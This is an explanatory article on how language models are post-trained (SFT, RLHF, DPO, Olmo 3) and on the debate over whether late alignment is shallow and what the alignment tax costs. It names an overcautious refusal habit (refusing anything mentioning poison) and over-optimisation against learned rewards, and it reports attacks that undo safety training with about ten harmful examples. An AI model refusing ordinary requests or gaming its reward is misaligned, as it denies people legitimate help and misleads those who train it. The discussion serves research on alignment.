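# Limits of post-training alignment and its cost to model capability

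## How a language model is trained and then aligned

A language model is a program that breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It writes a passage by repeatedly choosing a token based on these probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT in two broad phases. They first train a language model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to make the base model usable as an assistant or agent. Alignment is the work of getting the model to act as its users and developers intend, and most of it happens during post-training.

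Training a model only to predict text makes it surprisingly capable, but it doesn't produce an assistant. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) says a typical pretraining run uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and other documents. As an example of the result, he gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, which would be a perfectly good continuation of a web page.

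Lambert gives two possible answers to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A reads like a short encyclopedia entry and mentions the Apollo program, the successful landing in 1969, the spacecraft's descent to the surface, and samples. In answer B, people built a special rocket, and two astronauts landed on the moon, walked around and came home safely. Both are true and fluent, and a base model could produce either, or it could continue with more requests of the same sort, as a school worksheet would. Most parents would want B, but nothing in pretraining favours it, because the training objective only scores how well the model predicts text that someone happened to write.

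### Why alignment came second

Methods for learning from human judgement are older than useful language models. Lambert's timeline starts in 2008 with TAMER, a system that learned a reward from people's scores of an agent's actions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of clips of Atari play, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the technique to language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, a text predictor released in 2020, could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but OpenAI had not trained it to be an assistant. It already had a method for steering such a model, which was to train it on human judgements.

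In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they fine-tuned GPT-3, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, became the template for the next few years.

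Aligning the model after pretraining was also practical. People can compare two answers to the moon-landing prompt only if a model can already write readable ones. Human judgement is also expensive. OpenAI's contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings for tens of thousands of prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus, so it made sense to use their work on a model that had already learned a great deal. These reasons don't show that alignment works best when it comes last.

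### From two answers to a training signal

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. For the moon-landing prompt, a contractor might write something like answer B. Training then raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, using the same arithmetic as pretraining on different text. However, a demonstration gives the model no information about how much worse answer A would have been.

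In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine answers from the model for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer they replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer together.

A ranking contains no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Write *x* for the prompt and *r* for the reward. The probability that a person prefers B to A is then

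$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model's loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

Suppose the reward model gives B a reward of 1.5 and A a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that 73 percent of people would pick B, and if the contractor did pick B, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability would be 27 percent and the loss about 1.31, and training would push much harder to raise B's reward relative to A's. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, by setting the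 average reward of the contractors' demonstrations to 0.

Treating preference as a probability suits the data, because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted about 72 percent of choices by contractors whose comparisons they were trained on, and about 70 percent of choices by other contractors. So a reward model predicts a contractor's choice roughly as well as a second contractor would. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that it models the choices of a particular group of people, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

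In the third step the reward model takes over from the people. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, such as the moon-landing request, from a set that needs no human labels (about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT).
2. Let the current model write an answer.
3. Score the answer with the reward model, and subtract a penalty for drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, supplies the penalty.
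4. Adjust the model so that answers with high net scores become more probable, and repeat.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It worked well by the standard its designers chose, which was human preference. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, though the training reduced accuracy somewhat on public benchmarks.

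RLHF is cumbersome, however. It involves several models at once, and the main one has to keep writing new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around most of this. They showed that the model which best satisfies the RLHF objective determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so that one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

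$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. At first the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives B a 50 percent chance of being preferred to A. If training then doubles the probability of B and halves that of A, with β at 0.1, the chance rises only to about 53 percent. Each further update therefore still raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

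In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Lambert, who has used DPO on several open models, estimates that it gets about 80 percent or more of the final performance with far less effort. For later comparisons, it matters that RLHF is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written, while basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that may come from another model.

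### Helpfulness, refusal and checkable answers

The moon-landing pair trains helpfulness. A similar pair can train refusal if the prompt asks for help with a crime, the preferred answer politely refuses, and the rejected answer complies. Developers can also teach refusal without preference data by adding demonstrations of it to SFT. Helpfulness and refusal conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they trained the canonical RLHF model and left the harder design decisions for later, though in their final evaluations they told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

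Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on code, so the reward doesn't have to be learned from people's choices. Lambert credits the name to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025.

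The two signals could favour different answers to the moon landing question. If an answer passed by containing the year 1969, A would pass and B would fail, so training would favour the answer that the six-year-old can't follow. Lambert describes a weakness in each kind of reward. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a model optimised hard enough against it finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimisation. An exact reward avoids that approximation, but skill at the checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

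All of this is post-training, but much of it involves no preferences, and much of it has little to do with alignment. The boundary between alignment and the rest of post-training isn't sharp. For example, a program can check whether an answer stayed under fifty words, yet Ouyang and colleagues considered following such an instruction part of alignment.

### A current pipeline: Olmo 3

Most leading developers publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can trace a model's training from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. This section mainly describes the "Think" version of the larger one, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

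Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from academic PDFs, code and mathematics. Midtraining followed, with a shorter period of text prediction on selected documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this stage as between pretraining and post-training in computational scale, and typically used to broaden a model's domains and extend its context. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contained 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and raised the base model's average mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7. A further stage trained the model to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens. The mathematics score fell to 61.4 after that stage, so later training can reduce a model's abilities even when its purpose isn't alignment.

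About 14 percent of the midtraining tokens were instructions with answers or written-out reasoning, the same kinds of data used in post-training. When Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate mix, including such data improved results on every group of base-model benchmarks. A "base model" in 2025 had thus already been trained on many examples of assistant behaviour, which were not deliberately included in GPT-3's training data.

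Post-training then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The scores below cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), chat answers rated by an automated judge (AlpacaEval 2), and a set of safety tests.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Data | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million example answers | 66.2 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 answer pairs | 70.7 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
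| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | 72.5 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| The same, run about three times as long (Olmo 3.1) | same prompts | 78.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

The SFT answers came largely from other reasoning models, and just under 4 percent of them were responses to prompts about safety. The DPO stage departs further from InstructGPT because no person ranked the answers. For each prompt, the team took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Given the moon-landing request, the team would mark the larger model's answer as preferred even if a child would have liked the other one more.

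The purpose was to improve reasoning, and it succeeded where imitation had stopped working. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter version, further SFT on the preferred answers alone cut the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. So preference training can be capability training. (The "Instruct" version, which answers without a chain of thought, used more conventional preferences as well, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Because such pairs tend to favour the longer answer, the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens for chat.)

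The reinforcement learning stage mixed mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and general chat. Programs checked answers in the first three categories, and a language model scored each chat answer from 0 to 1. The moon-landing prompt would belong to the chat category. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ettinger and colleagues dropped InstructGPT's KL penalty at this stage to allow larger changes to the model, and reported that this caused no over-optimisation or instability.

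The table makes it hard to assign one effect to each stage. Safety rose most during the extended reinforcement learning, even though that stage used no dedicated safety dataset. Perhaps the judge's scores on chat caused the increase. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, safety was highest right after SFT, at 92.1, and fell to 89.5 by the end of training.

Most of the effort still goes into the base model. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, producing the base model took about 47 days and the original post-training about 9. But the extra run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think took another 21 days on 224 processors, roughly 12 percent of the processor time used in the first pretraining stage.

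Other training recipes from 2026 use these methods, though not always in the same order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) follows the same order as Olmo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares released models at successive stages. One of them, Apertus 1.5, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage. Another, an Olmo 3 variant, went straight from base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines RLHF with other signals, including programmatic checks and success at agentic tasks. That stage follows on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token of it.

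*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the greatest separation between alignment and the rest of training. The model's developers train one expert model for agentic work and another for alignment, each with a short SFT phase followed by reinforcement learning, and use both as teachers for the final model. Alignment is still part of post-training, but it runs alongside capability training instead of after it.

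## The argument that adjusting a finished model limits alignment

Alignment starts from a model that has already learned most of what it will know, whether it follows capability training, as in Olmo 3, or runs alongside it, as in Beam. Some researchers think this order is the problem. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) calls alignment "an afterthought" and compares it to "putting lipstick on a pig". The paper argues that nobody chose the order on its merits. In its account, early models were too weak for many people to worry about their values, so developers worked on capability. When values began to matter, developers kept their training procedure and added a correction at the end.

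Different critics put the complaint differently, but most of it fits into four premises:

1. Preference methods start from a finished model, and a penalty holds the result near it.
2. Post-training therefore changes how often the model does the things pretraining taught it, and replaces few of them.
3. Alignment is therefore either shallow, so that a little effort undoes it, or the product of changes so large that they damage the model's abilities.
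4. The effort that alignment takes therefore grows as models grow.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others, and each "therefore" needs checking as well.

### Who makes the argument

Aydin and colleagues worry that by the time post-training starts, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed". They propose "model raising", which means rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns values from the first token. *Moby Dick* would become the diary of someone reading *Moby Dick*, scripted conversations with a grandfather would teach kindness, and simple ideas would come before hard ones. They hope that knowledge and values learned together would be hard to separate.

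They ran no experiment, and they allow that early alignment might well not be enough on its own, in which case it would add a layer of protection to post-training. They also suggest that an existing assistant, aligned by the methods they criticise, should do the rewriting. They say this is safe because nobody would be trying to subvert the assistant while it worked. That's reasonable, but it means they accept that post-training can produce good behaviour in ordinary use, so their remaining objection is how easily someone can undo it.

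Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) open *Safety Pretraining* with a similar argument. They call the reduction in toxic output from alignment "at best, superficial" because attacks can still extract harmful content from aligned models. They also conclude that alignment is "not unlearning", since research on unlearning has found it very hard to remove what a model has learned. They add that post-training is expensive and needs a lot of annotated preference data. At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, hypothesize that post-training "cannot guarantee" fixing patterns learned in pretraining, and that by then it "may already be too late" to address safety and factuality. No training method guarantees such a fix, so it is more useful to compare success rates. Unlike Aydin and colleagues, both groups built and tested alternatives.

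Aydin and colleagues also quote Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, who called it "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models". His remark is about how powerful the models are, so it doesn't by itself show that aligning them late is the problem.

### What the penalty permits

The first premise has exact mathematics behind it. For one prompt *x*, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

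$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *y* runs over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β is the price of each unit of it.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Treat the probability of each answer as a free variable, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to π(y | x) and setting the result to zero gives

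$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π must equal log π_ref plus r/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

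DPO has the same target. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant term with Z(x) cancels, to get the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits the model directly to the solution above, for the reward that best explains people's choices. The two methods can still produce different models in practice, because neither reaches its optimum exactly.

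If a kind of answer scores 1 point more than every alternative and β is 0.2, training multiplies its probability by exp(5), or about 148, before rescaling. If the reference model gave it a probability of 0.001, its weight becomes 0.148 while everything else keeps a weight of 0.999, so its new probability is 0.148/1.147, or about 0.13. If it started at one in a billion, it ends at about 1.5 in ten million. After training, users will see the first kind of answer regularly, but the second will still be too rare to notice.

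(It has to be a *kind* of answer. Any particular paragraph has a minute probability, simply because it contains so many tokens. The formula works equally well for the total probability of all answers of one kind, such as polite refusals, if they earn the same reward.)

The result depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. With the same 1-point advantage, the formula gives:

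| β | Factor before rescaling | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 percent | 7 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13 percent | 1.5 in ten million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96 percent | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99 percent | 33 percent |

Only the advantage divided by β matters, so a larger advantage has the same effect as a smaller β. Under Bradley–Terry, a 1-point advantage means that 73 percent of people prefer the answer. If 98 percent did, the advantage would be 4 points, and even with β at 0.2 the one-in-a-billion answer would reach a probability of 33 percent. In practice, however, people can only approve of answers they see, and this model would almost never write that one.

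The formula also clarifies the second premise. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose contractors can't tell a correct account of the moon landing from one with a subtle error, and give both the same score. RLHF can make both more common than the encyclopedia entry, but it won't make the correct account more likely relative to the flawed one.

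If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the adjusted model does too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, the model settles on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model supports. A language model normally gives every token at least some probability, so in practice some answers are hard to reach rather than impossible.

### Moving the reference, or removing it

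Developers have several ways around this, and the simplest is to lower β. In the table, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the one-in-a-billion answer common. The model may then drift to answers that the reward model scores incorrectly, which is the over-optimisation problem.

They can also reset the reference to the current model and train again. If every round reaches its optimum, the factors multiply, so five rounds with β at 0.2 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to about 99 percent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using resets in practice. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model.

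In theory, training for *i* rounds with resets has the same optimum as training against a single reference with the penalty lowered to β/*i*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β on that schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. This is probably because each new penalty kept the model close to answers that the reward model could score accurately.

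*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. It measures a base model's "coverage" by how many attempts the model needs, on average, to produce an optimal answer. In one constructed case, the base model needs at most six, yet a basic reinforcement learning algorithm first makes the optimal answer exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. Training then takes exponentially long to recover. This happens with or without a penalty tied to the base model, because a penalty weak enough to allow real improvement is too weak to prevent the decline. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and the model still eventually reaches the optimum. This guarantee covers a simplified model that learns on top of fixed pretrained features, and the number of samples and training steps needed still depends on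 the base model's coverage.

Some recipes, such as Olmo 3's, drop the penalty, but others have found they need it. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. By the formula, a β that small multiplies the odds of an answer with a 1-point advantage by exp(10,000), so it puts no meaningful limit on how far the model can move from the reference. The penalty seems to have steadied training without imposing the constraint that the critics' argument depends on.

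The first premise is therefore too strong as a description of current post-training in general. But removing the KL penalty doesn't remove the starting model's influence, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a setting where they controlled everything the model had learned. They trained small language models on 9 million written games in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key fails a couple of times, the best move is to switch to another tool. They then applied reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

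When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem in groups, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch if it could expect about 35 groups with such a win. The team gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The team estimates that for a switch ten times rarer, a 50% chance would take about 40 times the original amount of training.

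The rarer a behaviour is, the harder it is to train into the model, and past some point nobody will attempt it. In one run of the same experiment, however, the model never tried the other tool on one of the nine test obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had picked up the general habit from the other eight. The formula doesn't account for this transfer because it treats every prompt separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it can learn a behaviour where it is common and apply it where it was rare.

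Evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared possible reasons why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT and attributed the difference to on-policy data rather than the penalty.

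The first premise is weakest for SFT, which usually has no KL penalty and doesn't depend on the model already producing good answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT can move a model arbitrarily far from the base model. A developer who wants an answer that the model would give one time in a billion can write some examples and train on them. In standard RLHF, the KL penalty measures distance from the model after SFT, so SFT can make a rare behaviour more common before the penalty applies.

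### Selecting from what pretraining taught

Many researchers accept the second premise but don't see it as a problem. They think pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training rightly selects from it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers.

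The two sides differ over whether alignment should remove knowledge from a model. Maini and colleagues are right that alignment isn't unlearning, but that is a failure only if removal was the goal. It may well be the goal for instructions on making a weapon. But a model that didn't know about the misconception, or most of what people know about deception and cruelty, would be worse at its job.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which cleaning up the pretraining data made post-training work worse, which is surprising evidence for the selection view. Li and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts designed to provoke it. Before post-training, a model with 10 percent of its data from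 4chan scored 46, and the model trained only on clean data scored 31. After DPO, the model trained on 4chan data scored 13 and the clean one scored 30. The two barely differed on a measure of general language ability. Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. However, the models were small, toxicity was scored automatically, and the comparison didn't test whether the effect of DPO lasts.

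The "superficial alignment hypothesis", a strong version of the selection view, holds that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tests a version of this by estimating how long a program has to be to get strong performance out of a model. For pretrained models, the program often had to be megabytes or even gigabytes long, but after post-training it was less than a kilobyte. So the pretrained models already had the ability, but it was hard to reach. *Represented but misread* lists some qualifications. Gains from post-training keep growing with more fine-tuning data. In some models, including Olmo 3 Think, post-training also reduced the information available at the point where the model answers, which is more than a change of format.

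Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They note as evidence that a base model's internal features usually keep their meaning after post-training, and that researchers have also found the direction that marks a model's "assistant" character in base models. They warn that reused features may be easier to find than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their view.

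The selection view gives developers a reason to change pretraining too, because post-training can only choose a good character if one is available. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes a similar position and treats early alignment as a better starting point for post-training. However, the announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises the possibility that models with longer and more intensive post-training will behave less like characters from their pretraining data. The second premise would then weaken as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

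### Too little change, or too much

Critics of post-training say that it changes a model too little to last, and also that it changes the model so much that it harms ability. Li and colleagues make both complaints within a few sentences of each other when they review earlier work. The complaints are hard to reconcile. If a penalty or on-policy training keeps the model near its starting point, shallow alignment is plausible, but the model should also keep its abilities, so the alignment tax should be low. Consistent with this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the model moves in KL divergence.

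Both complaints can still be true. They may describe different models, some trained gently and some hard. They can also be true of the same model, because the size of a change is separate from how hard it is to reverse. For example, post-training might give a model a crude habit of refusing anything that mentions poison. The model would be less useful to gardeners and pharmacists, even though a few training examples might be enough to remove the habit. KL divergence is also an average over some set of prompts, so a model can stay close to its reference on those prompts while changing a lot on others.

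But the third premise is that a developer has to accept one failure or the other, which is a stronger claim than that both occur. Testing it would require aligning the same base model at several strengths and measuring ability and durability at each. If every version whose alignment holds up under pressure has also lost ability, the results support the premise. A single setting that keeps both would refute it for that model and method.

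Each complaint also needs its own evidence. Showing that alignment is shallow requires evidence that further training removes it faster than other things the model learned in post-training, such as a new skill in mathematics, and with far less data than it took to instil. Evidence that further training can undo alignment isn't enough, since further training can undo almost anything. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow", cites attacks that needed only 10 harmful examples. Showing that late timing is the cause requires evidence that a model aligned earlier resists the same attack better.

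Showing that alignment training damaged a model requires comparing it with the same base model given the same post-training without the alignment data, because a gap between an assistant and its base model could come from any part of post-training. The case would be stronger if the gap widened with more intense alignment training and appeared on tasks unrelated to safety.

The rest of the argument gives the least support to the claim that effort grows with model size. The formula doesn't include model size. It depends on how likely the reference model is to give a good answer, and a larger model may well be more likely to, in which case the work of Huang and colleagues suggests that alignment would take less effort. The critics need a further assumption, for example that more pretraining makes old patterns harder to change. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theory along these lines, in which further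 training moves aligned models back towards their pretraining distribution. The direct test is to fix a standard of behaviour and record how many human judgements and how much computing it takes to reach it at several model sizes. Total effort could also rise while its share of the training budget falls, and a developer would probably care more about the share.

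## How to measure the alignment tax

Researchers who say that alignment damages a model usually call the damage an alignment tax. In the narrow sense that suits the argument about post-training, the tax is the ability a model loses through alignment training, relative to a stated comparison model. The term originally had a much broader meaning, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

### From any extra cost to lost ability

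Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano. He used it for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", when the alternative is a more competent AI that is less reliably trying to do what he wants. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had framed it in terms of time. Yudkowsky's proposal, which appears on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*, is that a careful project will take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every possible corner.

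The entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, an online forum, still counts developers' time and computing power alongside lost performance. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated these costs. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment work took OpenAI about 9 months for GPT-3, and he thought the team could later do it in 3. (AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a parallel division into performance, cost and date.)

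A developer can often reduce one part of the alignment tax by increasing another, for example by spending six more months on better data to avoid a loss of ability. A low performance tax therefore doesn't show that the total alignment tax was low.

The narrow sense was in use by 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues asked in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* whether aligned models would be weaker than "raw" ones. Ouyang and colleagues argued that the answer matters commercially because developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

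Leike also suggested expressing lost performance as the extra computing needed to recover it. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's single answer, the tax is 100 percent. This puts the loss in terms of money, which a customer would notice. However, the measure only works if more attempts can recover the ability, and they may not help if the model has lost a fact.

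### The formula, and a version that ignores gains

Most papers use a simple subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where S is the score on some test of general ability. A positive T is a loss and a negative T is a gain. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use the same subtraction after averaging the scores on several benchmarks.

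Averaging lets a gain in one place pay for a loss in another. Anyone who wants to count only the losses can use a one-sided version over K benchmarks:

$$T^{+} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; S_{\text{before},k} - S_{\text{after},k}\right)$$

If a model gains 6 points on coding and loses 6 on translation, T is 0 and T⁺ is 3. T⁺ is more useful to a translator, because the coding gain doesn't cancel the translation loss. But T⁺ is biased upward, because it counts scores that fall by chance and ignores those that rise by chance. If the difference on each benchmark has a standard error of 2.1 points, T⁺ will average about 0.8 even if training changed nothing.

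### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that alignment can make a model more capable. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its base version, and the leading labs all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they needed it to compete. The essay suggests that better techniques could improve the whole trade-off between capability and alignment, so that even a developer with no interest in safety would use them.

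LessWrong's entry, by contrast, treats "No Tax" as the best possible case. There is a good argument that the tax can't fall below zero if the comparison is with the best system anyone could build without having to align it. Aligned systems are among that builder's options, so the best aligned system can't beat the best system overall. A commenter on the essay applied similar reasoning to RLHF. The commenter doubted that the model would have been any less capable if raters had rewarded only helpfulness, and not harmlessness, and thought it might have been more capable.

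The essay's defenders replied that in some techniques, including RLHF, the gain in ability is part of how the technique works and not a separate use of it. That may be true, but the tax still can't fall below zero when the comparison is with the best possible unaligned system. In practice, researchers can only test particular models, and the tax measured against a particular model can easily be negative. I think it's best to report the negative number and state the comparison, since replacing it with zero throws away information.

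Another commenter cautioned that alignment work could make AI more useful on average, and so produce a negative alignment tax, even if a safe, very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

### Which model to compare with

In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 60 on a test, the SFT model made from it scores 66, and preference training lowers the score to 64. The developer also trains a helpful-only version, using the same preference training without the data about refusing harmful requests, and it scores 66.

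| Comparison model | Its score | Tax on the final model | What the difference covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | −4 | All post-training |
| SFT | 66 | +2 | All preference training |
| Helpful-only | 66 | +2 | The safety data |

All three numbers are correct. A company deciding whether to post-train its model should use the first, which shows no alignment tax. The critics' claim is about preference methods, so the SFT model is a better baseline for testing it. Comparing against the helpful-only version isolates the effect of the safety data. If the helpful-only version had scored 64, the safety data would have caused no loss, and the 2-point loss would have come from the rest of the preference training.

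(Even a helpful-only version involves a choice. If the developer simply drops the safety examples, it gets less training than the final model. If the developer replaces them, it gets more practice at being helpful.)

A paper's experiments don't always match its definition of the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues' formula uses the pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained. Their results therefore show how much capability a finished assistant loses in a further round of safety training. Readers can't use them to work out how much capability the model lost in the original post-training.

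In the same experiments, the more damaging training method differed between the two models, which a single figure for "alignment" would hide. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, safety training by SFT lowered the Llama model's score from 67 to 57, while DPO lowered it to 41. The Qwen model started at 64 and fell to 57 with SFT, but only to 63 with DPO.

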